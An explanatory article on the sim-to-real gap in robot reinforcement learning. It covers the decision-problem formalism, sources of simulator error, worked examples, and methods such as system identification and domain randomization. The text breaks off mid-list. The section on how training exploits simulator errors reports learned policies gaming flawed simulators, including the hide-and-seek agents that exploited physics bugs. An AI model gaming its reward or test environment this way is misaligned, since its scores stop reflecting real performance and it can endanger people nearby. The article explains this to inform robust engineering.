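# Training robot control policies in simulation and the laboratory before deployment, and the sim-to-real gap

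## What are a control policy and the sim-to-real gap?

A control policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations into commands. In robots that learn, the policy is usually a neural network, and engineers usually train it in a simulator, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, before running it on the real robot. No simulator matches the world exactly, and roboticists call the mismatch the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. Because of this gap, a robot can be less capable and less safe in the real world than it was in simulation.

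For example, a four-legged robot might have to walk from one door of a furnished room to another without touching anything. Its observations are the images from its camera and the joint angles measured by sensors in its legs. Its actions are the commands to its leg motors. The designers write a scoring rule that assigns a number, called the reward, after each action. The robot might get 100 points for reaching the far door and lose a tenth of a point for every step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole crossing, usually with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error. The robot tries actions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

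### The decision problem in symbols

The robot never has the whole room in view. A table leg may stand behind the sofa, and a camera image gives little indication of how slippery the rug is. The usual model for acting on such incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came earlier.) Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, write it as a list of seven items:

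M = (S, A, T, R, Z, O, γ)

- S is the set of states, meaning every possible configuration of the robot and its environment: the pose of the legs, the position of each chair, the friction of the rug.
- A is the set of actions, all the commands that the robot can execute.
- T, the transition dynamics, describes how the state changes given the current state and action.
- R is the reward function.
- Z is the set of possible observations.
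- O, the sensor model, links each state to the observation it produces.
- γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent.

The robot cannot observe the state directly, so in this model it keeps a belief bₜ, a probability distribution over states that it updates from its past actions and observations. A policy, written π, maps beliefs to actions. In practice, a compact summary of recent camera images and joint readings often replaces the belief. In a simulator, engineers can also give the policy the complete state without noise, which reduces the problem to an ordinary Markov decision process, but they cannot do this on a real robot.

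The expected return of a policy π in an environment M is then

J(π, M) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(bₜ)) ]

where sₜ is the state at step t and E is the average over all the crossings that could happen. Training is a search for the policy with the highest J. The value depends on the environment as well as on the policy, however, and the search usually takes place in an environment that is not the one that matters.

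### Why training starts in simulation

Robots mostly cannot learn from large fixed datasets, as language and vision models do, because each action changes what the robot's sensors pick up next. They need an environment that responds to their actions. Aljalbout and colleagues write that real-world data collection is limited by the cost of hardware, the need for people to attend the robot, and the difficulty of automating the work. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, often faster than real time. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 simulated robots would gather as much experience in one hour as a single real robot would in more than five months of continuous walking.

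Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. An engineer can compare two policies by starting them from the same spot, on the same rug and under the same lamp, whereas no two runs on hardware are quite alike. Simulated falls also do no damage. Early in training a policy is close to random, and a real four-legged robot that acted on it would soon damage itself or its surroundings. The survey's examples of clear successes from training in simulation include four-legged robots that walk robustly over difficult terrain and drone policies that beat human champions in races.

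### Simulation, laboratory, deployment

Many projects add a laboratory stage between the first simulator and deployment. They train or test the policy in a controlled setting that is closer to deployment than that simulator, such as a test track or a mock home. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for indoor navigation based on this sequence, and describes its laboratory training as more realistic and more safety-critical than its training in simulation.

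Each stage is more realistic than the last and mistakes do more harm, while engineers have less data and less control over the surroundings. In simulation, the robot can hit the table a million times without harm. In the laboratory it still explores, but Hsu and colleagues add a shield, which checks actions as the robot runs and replaces any predicted to lead to failure with one from a backup policy. In deployment, the robot enters rooms that were not part of its training. Hsu and colleagues compute lower bounds beforehand on expected performance and safety in unseen environments, which they put at 70 to 90 per cent. They then ran a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces, using colour images without depth measurements as its visual input.

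Some developers skip the laboratory and run a policy trained in simulation on the robot with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. Others fine-tune the policy, which means training it further on data from a narrower or more realistic setting.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

It is easy to use "sim-to-real gap" for two different things, how far the simulator is from the world and how much worse the robot does in the world. Aljalbout and colleagues keep them apart. For them the reality gap is a difference between environments, in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Its main components are a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

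dynamics gap = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

perception gap = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

The dynamics formula compares two probability distributions over the next state, one for the simulator and one for the real robot, given the same state s and action a. D is any suitable measure of how dissimilar the two distributions are, and the formula averages it over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. The perception formula does the same for sensor readings. Because the average covers only situations the real robot meets, simulator errors in other situations do not add to the gap, however large they are.

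The performance gap, by contrast, belongs to one particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's expected return in simulation and on the robot:

performance gap = | J(π, M_sim) − J(π, M_real) |

The two gaps are only loosely connected, as an invented example shows. A robot must walk 3 metres straight ahead, turn, and walk 2 metres through an opening between the sofa and the table, with 2 centimetres to spare on each side. Reaching the far door earns 100 points, each step subtracts 0.1, touching furniture ends the run, and rewards are not discounted. In the simulator, every step moves the robot exactly 10 centimetres, so crossing without touching anything takes 50 steps and earns 95 points. Let D be the distance in centimetres between the position the simulator predicts after one step and the position the real robot reaches.

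Suppose the real floor is slippery and a step covers only 7 centimetres. The dynamics gap is 3 centimetres per step, almost a third of a simulated step. But the policy steers by camera, so the robot walks until it is level with the opening, turns, and walks on until it reaches the door. This takes 43 steps before the turn and 29 after it. The return is 92.8 points, which makes the performance gap 2.2 points.

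Suppose instead that a real step covers 9.9 centimetres, a dynamics gap of only 0.1, but that training has produced a policy that counts steps, taking 30, turning, and then taking 20 more. This policy also earns 95 points in simulation. On the real floor, the errors add up to 3 centimetres over the first 30 steps, which is more than the opening allows, so the robot turns too early and touches the furniture five steps later, with a return of −3.5. Compared with the slippery floor, the dynamics gap is thirty times smaller, but the performance gap, at 98.5 points, is about forty-five times larger.

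The engineers could not have seen this problem in the simulated returns, because counting and looking work equally well when every step is the same length. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the general hazard that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and odd corner cases of the simulator, and can then endanger the robot and the people near it when transferred to hardware. They also conclude that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, provided that the policy is robust to the differences. The survey therefore states the aim of sim-to-real transfer as making the performance gap as small as possible. But the gap is informative only alongside the return itself, because a robot that never leaves the first door earns nothing in either environment and so has a gap of zero.

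### Failure, violations and the safety gap

For the robot in the furnished room, some outcomes are not just low-scoring but forbidden. The failure set is the set of states that the robot must never enter, here every state in which it touches furniture or a person. A safety violation is an entry into that set. Let V(π, M) be the share of crossings in environment M in which policy π leads to at least one violation. The safety gap then has the same form as the performance gap:

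safety gap = | V(π, M_sim) − V(π, M_real) |

The camera-guided policy touches nothing in either environment, so its safety gap is 0. The counting policy has no violations in simulation and one in every real crossing, so its safety gap is 1, the largest possible value. Because the gap is an absolute value, it does not show whether a policy is more or less safe in reality than in simulation. A policy that collides in 5 per cent of simulated crossings and 1 per cent of real ones has the same safety gap as one that collides in 1 per cent of simulated crossings and 5 per cent of real ones, but only the second gap is a cause for concern.

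One way to train for safety is to subtract points for each contact. The difficulty is that the learning algorithm then trades contacts against everything else in the score. If a contact costs 5 points and does not end the run, and a shortcut that grazes the table saves 60 steps, worth 6 points, the policy with the highest return grazes the table every time. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It is a decision problem in which reward is maximized while an expected cost stays under a budget:

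maximize J(π, M) subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here aₜ is the action at step t, c is a cost, and d is the budget. The cost could be, for example, 1 on entering the failure set and 0 otherwise. With this cost, if there is no discounting and the run ends at the first contact, the expected cost is the probability of a contact, so d = 0.01 allows a contact in one crossing in a hundred on average.

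The budget limits an average, so it doesn't limit the cost of any single crossing. It also applies only to M, the environment in which the expectation is taken. The counting policy, for example, uses none of its budget in the simulator but a hundred times its budget on the robot.

### Early experiments and Doyle's catch

The sim-to-real gap predates current neural networks. In the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics scored a population of candidate robot controllers, kept and recombined the better ones, and repeated this over many generations. Scoring every candidate on a real robot took far too long, so simulation was attractive. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

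Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the warning in the mid-1990s in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, from measurements of its motors and sensors. In the simulator, they evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for driving towards a lamp. One evolutionary run for obstacle avoidance simulated about 11 hours of driving and took about 40 minutes on a workstation. For each task, they made five runs with no noise in the simulator, five with the amount of noise measured on the real robot and five with double that amount. They then loaded the controllers onto the Khepera and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

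| Noise in the simulator | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double the measured amount | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers assigned the scores subjectively, and each average covers only five controllers, so the ranking is tentative. The individual failures are more informative. In simulation, one controller evolved without noise turned the robot exactly ninety degrees each time and circled the arena indefinitely, earning a high score. The real Khepera never turned by exactly the same angle twice, and because the controller ignored the sensors on one side, the robot ended up hitting objects. Too much noise also caused failures. A light-seeking controller evolved under double noise relied on random jolts in its sensor readings to drive forward. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from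 side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulation was viable, at least for simple cases, although some had suggested it was a dead end. They acknowledged that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots, and they expected their approach to become less feasible as the interaction between robot and surroundings grew more complex. They also reported an earlier attempt by other researchers, in which controllers for the same robot transferred badly until evolution continued for a few generations on the hardware, an early instance of fine-tuning. They suggested that extra noise might blur a simulator's errors, but found only inconclusive support for this. The idea closely resembles domain randomization, training across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters.

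Alderson and Doyle (2010) gave a broader warning from control engineering. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, they observed that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". They were writing about networked infrastructure, not robots, and the remark is an engineering judgement rather than a measured result. In 2016 the safety researcher David Woods applied it to autonomous systems under the name Doyle's catch, arguing that because the real world is far from ideal, a system needs to be robust enough to work there as well as in a demonstration.

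Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. The claim that a walking policy is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the property and the disturbances. Even if the camera-guided policy reliably reaches the door when the floor is slippery, it may fail in a dark room or when a child runs in front of the robot.

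## Where does a simulator differ from the physical robot?

A policy moved from a simulator to a physical robot meets many disturbances at once. Aljalbout and colleagues sort their causes into four groups: dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts them by part of the decision problem: observation, action, transition and reward. The two schemes cover largely the same faults, but the first makes it easier to trace a problem on the physical robot to its source because it sorts by the parts of the robot.

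### Dynamics

Most robot simulators treat every part of the robot as perfectly rigid. Real legs and frames bend and vibrate under load, and real joints have damping, springiness and play. A policy trained on rigid parts can behave unexpectedly when part of the robot or an object it handles deforms.

Contact is harder to model. When a rubber foot lands on a rug, the rubber deforms, friction varies with sliding speed, and the foot can stick, slip or lift off. To keep the calculation fast, simulators usually reduce the contact to a few points, simplify the friction law, or treat the surface as a spring with a damper. These shortcuts can produce internal forces that do not exist in reality, and grasps that hold in simulation but slip on the physical robot.

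A simulator with correct equations still needs accurate values for mass, inertia, friction and air drag. Some of these are difficult to measure, and some change over time. If the values are wrong, the robot typically overshoots or undershoots its target. The simulator also introduces errors by advancing in small time steps. For example, if it calculates each 10-millisecond step from the speed at the start of that step, a body dropped from rest falls 4.9 centimetres too little in the first second. These errors accumulate over a long task. Smaller steps reduce them but take longer to compute.

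Simulators rarely include the battery. Its voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current, by an amount that depends on its temperature and age. The available torque falls with the voltage, so a policy that works near the robot's limits can command more torque than the motors can deliver. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) reports a related limit in ANYmal, a four-legged robot. ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in simulation but about 3 on the ground, where the battery's 32-ampere current limit limited its speed.

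Wear and heat also change the robot. Joints loosen, materials lose stiffness, and motors and sensors behave differently when warm, so a simulator that matched the robot when it was new can be wrong months later. Simulated rooms tend to have cleaner layouts and simpler shapes than real ones, so a robot trained in them can collide with things the simulation leaves out.

### Sensing

Many simulators compute camera images as if light passed through an ideal pinhole, so the images lack lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion that occurs when a moving camera records an image row by row. Simulated depth images often lack the gaps and false readings that real depth cameras produce near the edges of objects or in strong ambient light. A policy trained on these cleaner images may fail to recognize an object or find its way in a real room.

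Simulated sensor noise also differs from real noise. Simulators commonly add an independent random error to each reading, with the same typical size every time. Real errors depend on the state and persist over time. For example, a depth camera is less accurate for distant surfaces, and motion, temperature and lighting all affect its readings. A policy trained with independent errors can learn to average them out, but averaging doesn't remove an error that persists across readings. Suppose each distance reading has a typical error of 5 centimetres. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 readings is typically off by 1 centimetre. If all 25 readings share the same error, the average is still off by 5 centimetres, and a policy that relies on it can bring the robot too close to the table.

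### Actuation

Simulated motors often produce torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command, whereas real motors take time to respond. This lag is measured by a time constant, the time a motor takes to complete about 63 per cent of a commanded change. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives a time constant of about 0.15 seconds for very small drones. At a common command interval of 0.02 seconds, such a motor completes only about an eighth of the change before the next command arrives.

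A policy trained without this lag overcorrects. When the drone tilts, the policy commands a correction, but the tilt has hardly changed by the next reading, so the policy commands more. By the time the motors respond fully, the correction is too large and the drone tips the other way. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* reports catastrophic oscillations in drones flown with such policies. *AirGym* (2025), a platform for training drones, warns that a policy may also learn to hover by switching its commands rapidly up and down, which a motor with lag cannot follow. On two-legged robots, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), neglecting the lag encourages overly aggressive or badly timed policies that become unstable on hardware.

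Gears have play between their teeth, called backlash, so when a joint reverses, the motor turns through the play before the leg moves. The electronics that drive the motor add delay and round off small commands, which causes jitter or dead zones near zero speed.

The manufacturer's control software usually also runs between the policy and the motor. It can filter or limit commands, and users often cannot inspect it. Bjelonic and colleagues measured its effect on a single hip motor. With the built-in compensation for friction and magnetic unevenness switched on, the joint behaved as if it had extra rotational inertia, equal to about half the drive's own. A simulator fitted to measurements taken with the compensation off would therefore be wrong for a robot that runs with it on.

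### System design

Communication in simulation is nearly perfect. On a real robot, messages arrive late or not at all, and many robots automatically slow to a stop after a long interruption, which simulators almost never include. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a training and deployment system for drones, identifies communication delay as one of two main sources of lag, alongside the motors. If engineers leave this delay out of the simulator, the drone often oscillates and can lose control. Software that runs at a different rate on the robot than in simulation can also make a policy unstable.

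Some differences come from safety measures on the real robot. Engineers often give it virtual walls, which are software boundaries it may not cross, and leave them out of the simulator. If the policy commands a step past a wall, the robot does not take it. Nothing like this happened in training, so the policy may not react sensibly.

The training set-up itself can be unrealistic. A simulated reward may use exact contact information that no sensor on the robot provides. Between runs, the simulator can place objects in precise positions or set them in motion, so the policy practises from starting points that are impossible to arrange on hardware.

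### A braking example

Small errors from different groups can add up. Suppose a robot moves towards a table at 1 metre per second and brakes as hard as its grip on the floor allows. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. In the simulator, μ is 0.6 and there is no delay. The policy has learned to brake 15 centimetres from the table, which leaves 6.5 centimetres to spare. The real floor may be more slippery, and the real brakes may act 0.1 seconds late.

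| Friction coefficient | Delay | Stopping distance | Result with 15 cm of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 8.5 cm | stops 6.5 cm from the table |
| 0.3 | none | 17 cm | hits the table at 0.34 m/s |
| 0.6 | 0.1 s | 18.5 cm | hits the table at 0.64 m/s |
| 0.3 | 0.1 s | 27 cm | hits the table at 0.84 m/s |

Either error alone uses up the clearance. The 0.1-second delay is the worse error, because the robot covers 10 centimetres at full speed before it starts to slow down. With both errors, the robot could stop in time only if it were moving at about 0.69 metres per second or less.

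### Simulated people

People are harder to model than floors or motors because their behaviour depends on context and is often irrational. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulations therefore usually contain simplified people who follow predefined motions and react to the robot in basic ways. They warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions in this simulated behaviour.

If every simulated person steps aside when the robot comes within a metre, braking for people slows the robot without preventing any collisions, so training gradually eliminates it. The robot learns to walk straight at people and touches no one in a million simulated crossings, but a real person looking at a phone may not step aside. If simulated people instead walk fixed routes at constant speed, the policy can learn to cut closely behind them, and will then run into someone who stops to pick up keys.

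Engineers can hang a robot from a crane and measure its joints, but they have no comparable way to measure how a visitor will behave. The visitor may also change course in response to the robot.

### How training exploits simulator errors

For a policy chosen in advance, a simulator's errors may raise the score or lower it. But a learning algorithm picks the policy that scores highest in the simulator, and that score has two parts:

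J(π, M_sim) = J(π, M_real) + e(π)

Here e(π) is the simulator's error for policy π. A search for the highest simulated score favours policies with a large positive error just as much as policies that work well on the robot. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies would each earn 50 points on the robot, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring candidate would earn about 66 points in simulation but still only 50 on the robot.

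Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated return, rather than choosing from a fixed list of policies. For example, if an error in the contact model pushes the robot slightly forward whenever a foot presses against a table leg, a robot that brushes a table leg by accident reaches the door sooner and scores a little more. The next update makes such contacts more likely, and after many updates the robot walks from table leg to table leg. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this a well-known failure mode and argues that an optimizer will inevitably find even tiny inaccuracies. Minimizing one-step prediction error, the usual way to fit a learned simulator, does not prevent this, because a small average error can still include a few large errors for the optimizer to find.

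*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2020 case in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The agents kept finding bugs in the physics engine, even after earlier ones were fixed. Eventually the seekers learned to get around the hiders' forts by surfing on boxes. The experiment involved no physical robot, but these agents also learned by reinforcement learning.

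A simulator error that makes a task harder gives a policy less to exploit than one that makes it easier. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an aircraft policy trained in a simulator where a bug made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The team discovered the bug only after the aircraft had successfully intercepted real targets in flight tests. Such errors are not always harmless, because a policy can come to depend on what looks like a handicap, as happened with the Khepera controller that needed double noise to drive forward.

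Running a policy in a second physics engine can show whether it exploits quirks of the first. Zhai, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Throw*, trained a drone to swing a tennis ball on a 33-centimetre cord and release it at a target. When they ran the policy in a second engine, the mean landing error grew by less than 0.3 centimetres, so the policy probably did not rely on quirks of the first. But both tests used the same model of the drone's motors and aerodynamics, so the comparison would not have revealed a mistake in that model.

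### Offline replay error

Engineers can also compare the simulator with recordings from the robot. They take the actions from a real run, feed them to the simulator from the same starting state, and measure how far the two paths drift apart:

replay error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real) ‖²

T is the number of time steps, and the two states are those of the simulated and the real robot at step t. The replay is open-loop, meaning that the policy doesn't observe the simulated result and cannot correct it. The test needs only logged data, and it detects wrong values for mass, joint friction and delay, provided that these properties affected the recorded motion. It can also guide corrections to the simulator. *REALM* (2025), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, adjusted 14 joint parameters until replayed arm movements matched the real ones as closely as possible.

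A low replay error does not guarantee a small performance gap. In the earlier example of the furnished room, the camera-guided robot lost only 2.2 points on the slippery floor, but its replay error would be large because its first 43 steps, at 10 centimetres each instead of 7, would take the simulated robot 1.3 metres past the opening. The step-counting robot drifted by only 3 centimetres before its turn, but then hit the furniture. Replay error ranks these two cases in the wrong order because it ignores how the policy uses feedback.

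The replay test also covers only what the robot did during the recording. Suppose the robot in the braking example always braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared. It would stop in 25 centimetres with a friction coefficient of either 0.6 or 0.3, since both floors provide enough grip. The replay would match the recording even if the simulated friction were twice the real value, and only a hard stop would reveal the mistake. The test also doesn't check the camera model, because it replays the recorded actions without new images.

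Errors in different parameters can also cancel out. Bjelonic and colleagues show that multiplying a joint's inertia, damping, friction and controller gains by the same factor leaves its motion unchanged, as long as no torque limit is reached. They therefore had to know the gains before they could fit the other parameters.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found a similar weakness in predictions over short horizons. The study examined a published neural network that predicts ANYmal's motion and serves as a simulator for training policies. Singh trained 18 copies of the network further on new data. All 18 predicted motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk in a separate physics simulator. Removing 30 per cent of a network's weights left it with 90 per cent of its predictive skill one step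 ahead but only 39 per cent two seconds ahead.

The recording that Singh used to train new networks may allow exploitation because it contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. A network trained on it alone has no example of a fall. Singh worked independently and without a physical robot, and the planned tests of which checks best predict walking were inconclusive. The results give reason for caution about short-range accuracy, but they do not measure transfer to a real robot.

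### Which causes matter most?

For walking robots, the most direct evidence suggests that the simulator differs from the physical robot in how the joints behave. Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies for ANYmal with the same rewards, in simulators that modelled the joints differently. The first simulator used only the standard description of the robot's shape and mass. The second added a neural network, supplied by the manufacturer, that predicts how the joints respond. For the third, the researchers fitted each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, plus a single delay, to about 20 seconds of motion with the legs swinging in the air.

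They then commanded the real robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second. Using the policy trained without a joint model, it lost control within about 3 seconds and a crane had to catch it. Using either of the other policies, it walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second. The fitted delay was only 7.5 milliseconds. Because these policies worked even though the fit used no contact data, the result suggests that joint behaviour was the main obstacle for walking without cameras. But the training also varied ground friction and included random pushes, so the successful policies may have worked despite substantial contact errors.

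Tests on a wheeled humanoid gave similar results. In *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025), adding measured joint friction and delay brought simulated joint motion much closer to the real motion, and the researchers attributed most of the remaining difference to friction and delay as well. For two-legged robots, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* recommends starting with the body's masses and inertias, because long chains of limbs amplify small errors. It places contact and terrain next, though this order is a judgement and was not measured.

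For robot arms and hands, the evidence is mostly lists of differences and reports of individual failures, rather than measurements of how much each difference contributes to the gap. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, concludes that careful modelling can often reduce errors in geometry and calibration, but that delay, backlash, friction and contact are harder to eliminate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) names perception, actuators, contact and unfamiliar states as the main gaps for a robot hand. In *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026), researchers ran a policy on a real KUKA arm with no further training, and it succeeded in 95 of 120 attempts across six tasks. It opened a drawer in 14 of 20 attempts. Unlike the simulated drawer, the real one tilted slightly downwards when pulled, and the arm followed it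 into the table and triggered its safety limits.

Drone researchers have done the most to separate the causes of the sim-to-real gap. Zhai and colleagues removed or simplified one part of their simulator at a time. After each change, they retrained the throwing policy and ran it on the real drone, with the target 2 metres away.

| Simulator used for training | Mean landing error on the real drone |
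|---|---|
| Complete | 8.8 cm |
| No motor lag | 25.4 cm |
| Rigid rod instead of flexible cord | 30.6 cm |
| No aerodynamics | 34.2 cm |
| Simplified low-level controller | 38.6 cm |

Each change made the error roughly three to four times larger. How the four changes rank is less certain, because each figure comes from a single policy and five throws, compared with thirty for the complete simulator. Throwing is also an unusually sensitive test, since the drone cannot correct the ball's path after releasing it.

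Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) found in *Crazyflow* that software faults can matter as much as physics. They flew a small Crazyflie drone and compared its path with simulated flights under the same controller. In one simulator, CrazySim, the physics could run at 0.91 times real speed while the drone's control software ran in real time. They added four corrections, then undid each in turn. Without synchronized clocks, the position error was 1.7 to 2.4 times as large. Undoing the refined rotor model, or reversing the sign of the propellers' gyroscopic effect, changed this error by less than a millimetre. CrazySim's default version also had a typo that made one propeller's aerodynamic term ten times larger than the others'.

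The remaining correction accounted for the twist that a drone's body receives when its rotors speed up or slow down. Without it, the simulated drone could not reliably complete the circular flights. Another simulator, Flightmare, also omits this twist, and its simulated drone crashed 2.2 seconds into a fast circle that the real drone completed. Flightmare was designed for racing drones, whose motors respond so quickly that omitting the twist does no harm.

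## How are policies trained in simulation to work on hardware?

Engineers can respond to a simulator's errors by making the simulator more accurate, which reduces the reality gap, or by training a policy that tolerates the gap. Aljalbout and colleagues classify the field's methods this way, but their general recipe combines the two approaches. Engineers model everything that matters for the task, reduce the gap as far as they can, and choose a training method that handles the rest. Then they test the policy on the robot, adjust the simulator and train again.

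### Making the simulator more accurate

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real robot. In its simplest form, engineers search for the parameters λ that give the smallest replay error:

λ* = argmin over λ of Σₜ ‖ sₜ(sim, λ) − sₜ(real) ‖²

The parameters can include masses, friction, and the delay and update rate of the control software. Some projects repeat the search after each round of tests on the robot.

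As in the replay test, errors in different parameters can cancel out. Suppose a robot arm pushes a block slowly across a table and meets a resistance of 3.9 newtons. A 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 would explain this, and so would a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2. Simulation-based inference keeps both explanations. It uses Bayes' rule to give every set of parameters a probability in the light of the data:

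p(λ | data) ∝ p(data | λ) · p(λ)

For most physics simulators, nobody can calculate p(data | λ), the likelihood of the data given simulator parameters λ, exactly, because that would require summing over every path the simulator could generate. Recent methods therefore train a neural network to output a distribution over λ directly. Engineers can then train the policy across that distribution instead of relying on a single estimate.

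For motors, even the form of the equations may be uncertain. Each joint of the ANYmal robot contains a motor, gears, a spring and several layers of control software. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) modelled the whole assembly with one small neural network. They moved the robot's feet up and down in waves of varying size and speed, occasionally pushed the robot by hand, and recorded the 12 joints in parallel. This gave them more than a million samples in less than four minutes. The network predicts a joint's torque from its position error and velocity now and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. On data from walking and running, its average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for an ideal motor model with no lag or delay.

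The researchers joined this network to a standard rigid-body simulator and trained policies in it. They expected their estimates of the robot's mass properties to be off by up to 20 per cent, so they also varied those properties across 30 versions of the simulated robot. Nine days of simulated walking took four hours on a desktop computer. The real ANYmal then ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating its previous record of 1.2, and got back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried.

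Policies trained with the ideal motor model fell before completing a single step. So did policies trained with a detailed hand-built model, which included the joint's actual control code and had been tuned for more than a week. The training procedure was otherwise identical, so the comparison is good evidence that this robot needed the learned joint model. Robots with simpler drives may not need one. The researchers cite Minitaur, a smaller four-legged robot whose motors drive its legs directly, for which other researchers had succeeded using equations instead of a learned model.

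### Correcting the simulator's output

An actuator model replaces one part of the simulator. A learned residual model leaves the simulator alone and adds a correction to its prediction:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here f is the simulator's prediction of the next state, and engineers fit r to the differences between these predictions and recordings from the robot. A residual model can capture effects for which the simulator has no parameter, such as bending in a robot that the simulator treats as rigid. Other methods correct the action instead. In 2016 work described by Aljalbout and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues trained a model to translate each simulated action into the real action that would produce the intended movement. On the slippery floor where a commanded 10-centimetre step covers only 7 centimetres, such a model would command a step of about 14 centimetres to cover the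 intended 10.

Residual models contributed to the best-known result in drone racing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. The team trained a policy in simulation, then flew it around the real track while an external motion-capture system supplied the drone's exact position. They also recorded data from the drone's own sensors during these flights, which showed how far its position estimates and simulated motion differed from its actual position and motion.

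The motion errors were largely repeatable, so the team predicted them from the most similar recorded cases. The errors in estimated position were more random, so the team modeled them with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a spread of likely values instead of a single one. The team added both corrections to the simulator and fine-tuned the policy there.

Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. The races were an uneven test of skill because Swift reacts in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and measures accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel. The pilots' cameras, though, refreshed four times as fast.

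The more important limit for transfer is that the corrections came from the track where Swift raced. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the errors depend on the surroundings, the track, the drone and its sensors. A residual model fitted in one place therefore predicts the errors in another poorly. They also warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes how the track looks.

### Rebuilding the real scene

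Engineers can also build the simulated environment from images of the place where the robot will work, an approach called real-to-sim. Software reconstructs a room's shapes from photographs taken at several angles, and some newer methods produce a complete 3D model of an object from a single image. Related techniques generate realistic views from positions where nobody took a photograph.

Appearance and shape are easier to capture than mass or the way parts move. A scan of a furnished room shows where the cabinet stands, but not how heavy it is or which way its door opens. Aljalbout and colleagues note that it is particularly hard to work out how objects move from a recording in which nothing moves them. Recent methods use large pretrained models to infer hinges and drawers from images, which gives a reasonable starting point but still leaves a considerable gap.

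A simpler option is to choose inputs and movements that are easy to simulate. Depth images usually have a smaller reality gap than colour images, since colour depends on light and materials. A slow-moving robot is less sensitive to delays and modelling errors than a fast one, so some teams restrict the robot to gentle movements at first.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization accepts that nobody knows the true parameters and trains the policy across many simulators whose parameters vary at random. Let M_λ be the simulator with parameters λ, and let P be the distribution from which the parameters come. The objective is

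maximize over π: E[ J(π, M_λ) ], with λ drawn from P

Ordinary training maximizes a policy's expected return in a simulator with one fixed set of physical parameters. Domain randomization varies those parameters, so a policy scores well only if it performs well on average across their whole distribution. Behavior that works only at one exact friction value adds little to the score. Randomization does not correct errors that all the simulators share. If every simulator treats a rug as rigid, varying its friction will not prepare the robot for a soft rug.

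Engineers usually give each parameter its own range and draw from it uniformly. One pass through the training loop then looks like this:

1. Draw a set of parameters, for example a friction coefficient of 0.43 and a delay of 0.06 seconds, and set up a simulator with them.
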